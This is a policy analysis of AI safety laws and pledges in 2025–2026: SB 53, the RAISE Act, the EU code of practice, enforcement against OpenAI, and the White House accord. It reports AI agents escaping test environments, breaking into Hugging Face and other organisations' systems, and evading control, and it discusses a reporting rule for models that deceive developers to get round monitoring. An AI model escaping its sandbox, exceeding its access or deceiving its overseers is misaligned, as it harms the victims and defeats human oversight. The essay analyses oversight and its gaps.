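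New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

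California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion takes in in less than 18 minutes. The European maximum, 3 percent of yearly revenue, would be $900 million for the same developer, or 11 days' revenue. Suppose it can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before the safety report is ready, with a 20 percent chance of a fine. The maximum fine would then cost it an average of $200,000 in California and $180 million in Europe. The Commission is unlikely to fine anyone that much for a late report, but California's fine is too small to change the developer's decision.

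SB 53 also leaves most of the substance to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence for better laws later, since companies have much of the expertise and the technology changes quickly.

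### A code that companies may refuse

The AI Act describes its duties in general terms, so thirteen independent experts drafted a code of practice that spells them out. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model, and report serious incidents within days.

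Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but they must obey the Act. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), signers can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that refuse to sign must show compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Denmark had similarly refunded a carbon tax to firms that signed an agreement. The American government exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but even companies that disliked the code had good reason to accept it.

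About 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to meet the rules on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

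Six of the seven leading American developers therefore accepted the safety chapter. Their acceptance is weak evidence that they would take on such duties voluntarily, because the Act applied to them whether they signed or not. Meta's refusal is equally weak evidence of lower standards, since it had published a safety framework in February 2025.

### Frameworks and release reports

Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the Seoul deadline, six months before the European duties began.

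xAI is the best candidate for a company that acted only when the law applied. It had just a draft at the Seoul deadline, signed the European safety chapter on 31 July 2025, and published its final framework in August, the month the duties began. It published its late safety report on Grok 4 at about the same time. But the Act did not yet require that report, because Grok 4 went on sale in July and so had until 2027. Safety researchers at rival companies had been criticising xAI all summer, and their criticism may explain both documents.

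Mistral signed the whole code but still had no framework on METR's list four months later. It may still have obeyed the law, because under the code companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is needed to deal with the risks. A company that moves from the Seoul pledge to the European code can therefore disclose more to a regulator but less to the public than it did before.

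Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause from that policy. Keeping two documents lets a company make voluntary promises beyond those a state can fine it for breaking.

Release reports are harder to compare before and after the law. In 2025, before SB 53, Google, xAI and OpenAI each released a model with a late or missing report. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. But it had usually published on time before the law, apart from GPT-4.1, so its record hardly changed.

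The law made a bigger difference to the status of companies' safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability, and its framework required safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

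By 2026 the dispute was about a possible fine, not just a broken promise as it would have been in 2024, although the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the episode embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The case also shows a drawback of making such plans binding. A company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with a precise framework, so its lawyers have reason to prefer words like "may".

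### Incidents that nobody had to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, though it seems to be the kind of event that legislators had in mind.

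Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how the law could miss it. The California, New York and Illinois laws define four kinds of incident in identical words, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. On that definition, a developer whose model weights are stolen need not report the theft unless somebody gets hurt. The fourth kind has three conditions:

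- The model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the last, because it hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. They added that officials often need a report to judge whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but these conditions require that judgment before a report is made.

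The public therefore relied mostly on voluntary disclosure by the companies and their victims. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. OpenAI had also not disclosed the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters later linked to its agents.

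European officials were no better informed. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

Companies may be sending California other reports that the public can't see. CalMatters (2025) explained that these reports are exempt from public records requests and that the state will publish its first summary in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

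OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This change fits the two-developer game, because a company that has had to admit its own failures in public gains from a rule that makes its rivals admit theirs.

### Staff who raise concerns

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments protected employees who report dangers, and companies mostly did not address the matter themselves. OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise it in 2024, after the press reported on those agreements. By July 2025, it was the only one of seven developers assessed by the Future of Life Institute to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

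SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and lets employees sue if the company retaliates. These protections are probably the law's clearest addition to what companies had promised. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who is protected. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a test environment is insecure may have to rely on older, more general laws.

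### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission was still drafting its procedure for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google*). The Commission will normally have five years to impose a fine, but under the draft several steps in an investigation would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies may therefore wait a long time to learn how much they will be fined for a violation.

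California has moved faster, but mainly with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and obstructed the investigation. It also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a general investigation revealed far more than the law written for AI incidents, although Bonta complains that OpenAI still withheld most of the details.

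Four days earlier, several campaign groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but not damages. No court has yet ruled on either set of claims.

Nonnecke predicted something like this in 2023, though she expected the Federal Trade Commission to bring the cases. A company that tells the public it tests its models safely can be sued if it doesn't, even where no AI law sets a testing standard. The risk is that companies will respond by giving the public fewer or weaker assurances.

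### Where legislators found their text

The record only partly supports the view that pledges failed and law worked. The laws gave some staff new rights and regulators new powers, and may have led xAI to act sooner. But most developers had already published frameworks, and the incident rules missed the most serious incident of the year.

The other reading, that pledges supplied much of what the laws contain, has better support. The table matches legal duties with earlier promises.

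| Legal duty | Earlier promise |
|---|---|
| Write a safety framework (California, New York, EU code) | Seoul, 2024, and Anthropic's own policy, 2023 |
| Report on a new model's abilities and risks (all three) | White House, 2023 |
| Explain how the company secures "unreleased model weights" (California) | White House, 2023, in the same three words |
| Disclose the part that outside testers played (California) | White House, 2023, which promised outside testing |
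| Report serious incidents (all three) | G7 code of conduct, 2023, in general terms |
| Go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable (EU code) | Seoul, 2024 |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | None at the White House or Seoul |

According to SB 53's preamble, major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently enough. The bill's history fits this account. It did not require frameworks when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says he added that requirement in July, drawing on a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom. By then, legislators had about a dozen published frameworks to look at.

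Still, California could have written a law without the Seoul pledge. Wiener had introduced a tougher bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It too required safety plans, along with yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it that September. The audits and the shutdown requirement went further than anything companies had promised, and SB 53 included neither. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 further before passing it, after lobbying by the industry.

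The pledges may therefore have limited the law as well as made it easier to write. A legislator who asks for what companies already do meets less resistance, and companies can present anything further as extreme. Lobbying could have produced the same result without any pledge, and nobody has separated the two effects. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence that pledges delay laws, because the members of Congress who urged it objected that the risks the bill addressed were "hypothetical", not that companies were already dealing with them.

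A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Both may be right, but both had favoured stronger rules from the start. A law in force from 2025 would also have had to define an incident before anyone had seen one like this attack.

### Other things that changed in the same months

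Models became much more dangerous while the laws were coming into force. OpenAI first rated a model "High" for hacking ability in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and warned six months later that Astra might be "Critical". A careful company would have tested and reported more in 2026 even without a law. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta by the end of September. Fifteen states had also joined in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General). Any company that became more open that autumn therefore had several reasons to do so.

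The laws also overlap. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came under the European duties in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and could anticipate both well before then. A company that improved its reports in late 2025 might have been complying with the European law, preparing for California's or keeping its Seoul pledge. The comparison with European carmakers was easier because one law replaced one pledge and officials measured the same quantity throughout.

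New York may offer a better test because its RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, while defining incidents in the same way. If the same companies start reporting within three days once 1 January 2027 has passed, the law will be the most likely reason, but outsiders can tell only if the states publish the dates.

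## The White House accord and other pledges of late 2026

While California and the European Union were starting to apply their laws, the American federal government asked developers for another pledge. It was under pressure to act after a series of security incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) includes Google among the developers that had incidents and notes that the victims included government agencies.

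### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such tools matter because a developer that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have too.

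In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Unlike in French planning, where officials asked for restraint, the request here came from the heads of leading companies, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. The call was also good publicity, and their companies kept competing. On 29 September Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

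The federal government had already shown that it could hold back a model. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on the models' security before making them available again, as Fortune (2026) reported. But President Trump did not want a general slowdown. Hours before the companies signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He also played down cooperation with China, saying America was ahead, although the two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

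### A draft from Meta

Trump held a lunch for technology executives at the White House on 29 September, and six of the companies there signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some reports call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), it grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft round before the lunch. Two people familiar with the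 meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

The government therefore mainly hosted the process, and the companies shaped their own pledge, as in the English Responsibility Deal. The accord contains no commitment to delay or cancel a model, although the heads of several signing companies had just called for a slowdown, which the government did not want. Zuckerberg described it as something "the whole industry could come to", and a text that every company can accept will contain no more than the least willing one is prepared to promise.

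The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI, but the group is the same. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had accepted the 2023 White House commitments and the European code, so they do not oppose pledges in general.

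Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine these complex models, although the accord calls for outside auditors to do roughly that.

### Four commitments and their dates

The accord is less than 400 words long. It asks companies that train and release frontier models for four layers of control:

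1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It watches for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** These staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls work.
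4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took joint charge of a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches. According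 to Stan, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on these:

| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum standards in place |
| Internal team | Form it | |
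| Outside auditor | Hire one | |
| Board committee | | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. At the same time, the task force and the companies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption. People had speculated for days that an AI breakthrough might break older encryption, so the companies were also using the occasion to share information.

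Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. This is reasonable, because the Seoul pledge had its clearest effect on documents that were due by a fixed date. From January, a journalist or a senator can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. But the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the dates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

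Much of the substance is still undefined. The companies have to hire an auditor by 31 December, but the audit has no deadline. If it takes six months, a company that replaces its best model every four months will have released at least one new model before the auditor reports. The internal controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but 高 and Faisal both point out that nobody has fully defined the term. There is a date for minimum standards but none for putting all the safeguards into practice. The published terms also do not require companies to release the auditors' findings.

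### What would be new for the six signers

Parts of the accord describe what the companies already did or had already promised, as Rugaber and colleagues observed. The table shows when each signer first published a safety framework and when it agreed to let the federal testing centre, now called CAISI, examine its models.

| Signer | First safety framework | Federal testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
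| Anthropic | September 2023 | August 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | August 2024 |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Not among the five companies with agreements by May 2026 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Not among the five companies with agreements by May 2026 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | August 2025, after a draft in February | May 2026 |

All six therefore had written internal controls of some kind before the accord. The demand that models stay out of other systems is more specific than most of what their frameworks contained, and it is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. But OpenAI had already begun in August to monitor its models more closely during training, so the accord did not cause that change.

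The second commitment could have added more. Companies that build frontier models generally have safety staff, but the accord calls for people who check that staff's work, much as a bank's internal auditors check its traders. The White House's December statement is looser and mentions only a team "to monitor model safety", which an existing safety team could satisfy unchanged. OpenAI may still need to show that it has such a team, given the disputed report that it disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July.

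The accord's most substantial addition is an outside audit. Government testers can check whether a model will help someone hack a hospital, and an auditor should also check whether anyone at the company reads the alert when a model attempts such a hack itself. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. A proper audit would go further than the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The change could be even larger for Meta and Nvidia, which had no federal testing agreement by May. However, the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company that already pays outsiders to test its models might say that they qualify.

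The board committee will probably take the least effort. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024 and gave it the power to delay a release. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, which must have an audit committee of independent directors, and they could give that committee the extra work. One meeting in January would then be enough to meet the deadline. At SpaceX, much depends on how independent the directors are of Musk.

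Comparing the signers with Microsoft and Amazon could give a rough estimate of how much the accord changed what its signers did. Microsoft and Amazon are similar companies whose leaders were at the lunch, but they made no promise. If all six signers have hired safety auditors by January and neither Microsoft nor Amazon has, the accord is a likely reason. If both have hired auditors too, customers, insurers or the coming state rules may explain more. Two companies make a very small comparison group, and they might copy the signers to avoid looking careless, which would hide some of the accord's effect.

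### Self-policing and its critics

The accord has supporters outside the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions open. The signers mostly defended it as a beginning. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned".

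Speed is a good argument for a pledge. The companies went from a conversation at dinner to a signed text in about a week, and the first deadlines fall three months after that. California's SB 53 took almost a year from introduction to taking effect. Because incidents were happening every few weeks in the summer of 2026, an imperfect audit in early 2027 may be worth more than a better one in 2029.

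Critics respond that the companies have little reason to take the audit seriously. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that ignored the principles, and pointed out that an audit will not stop a model from breaking into another system. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved.

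Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. Liability would work like the penalty for skipping a test in the two-developer game. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay, and nobody is sure how existing law applies to AI agents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

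Liability and audits could also reinforce each other. If an auditor warns a company in writing about a weak safeguard and the company does nothing, the warning could help a victim win in court. The company would have a strong reason to fix the safeguard, but it would also have a reason to choose an auditor who writes down as little as possible, and the accord does not prevent that.

Musk joked that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That isn't quite right, since the accord requires independent auditors, but inspection by rivals would not necessarily be worse, because rivals have both the expertise and a motive to find faults. However, the AI accord has no regulator behind it, as the American nuclear industry's safety institute did.

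### A substitute for federal law, or a first draft

The accord ends with the suggestion that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Basu reads this as leaving open the possibility of a tougher federal regime. But most of what the administration and congressional leaders said that autumn suggests they saw the accord as an alternative to a law. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes. Speaker Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg had led to the accord, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that agreement was hard to reach. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". When the Super Intelligence Force met in October, it did not discuss any new laws or rules.

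In August, the administration had taken the same approach to testing models, with a voluntary framework that it did not publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The accord is at least public, which makes it easier for legislators to copy.

They may want to, because Democrats will lead the new Congress that meets in January 2027. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the task force to speed up defensive AI tools and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. They asked the White House to act but did not propose turning the accord into law. Bill Gates went further on 4 December, calling for a separate AI regulator in an open letter to Congress.

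The companies therefore agreed to dates just as the threat of regulation was growing. Segerson and Miceli's model implies that they had more reason to offer something in December than in September. The timing is weak evidence that the threat moved them, though, because the task force had its own February deadline and would have wanted results by then anyway. The threat is also limited while Trump opposes legislation, since Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. For now the accord is taking the place of a federal law, and it could become a draft for one if the politics change. Experiments on earlier pledges suggest that it might also weaken support for strict rules in the meantime.

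### A signer who asked for a law

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed following it with a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The law would let the government block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

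The accord already covers risk assessment and outside scrutiny to some extent, but it has nothing like the proposal's power to block training or its compulsory wait, which are the parts that would slow developers down. OpenAI's own rules delayed Astra by at most 27 days, and the compulsory wait would be two to three times as long. A company that waited that long on its own could lose its lead, but a law would make its American rivals wait as well. In February, Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

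The proposal is good evidence that one signer does not expect pledges to slow development. It does not show that the accord disappointed him, because he had called for a slowdown before he signed it, and by November the accord had hardly been tested. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that his company was shaping the rules to suit itself. A large developer can certainly afford inspections more easily than a newcomer can. But the compulsory wait would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so self-interest does not explain the whole plan. A more serious objection is that an American law could not make a Chinese developer wait, which is one reason the July letter called for an international effort.

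### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed ten principles for responsible AI in Britain. King Charles had invited them to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the text. The signers promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. They also promise to respect human dignity and protect the environment.

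LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Microsoft signed them although it had stayed out of the White House accord. A company can accept principles this general more easily than a promise to hire an auditor by a set date. The principles may influence how executives talk about AI, but an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken one.
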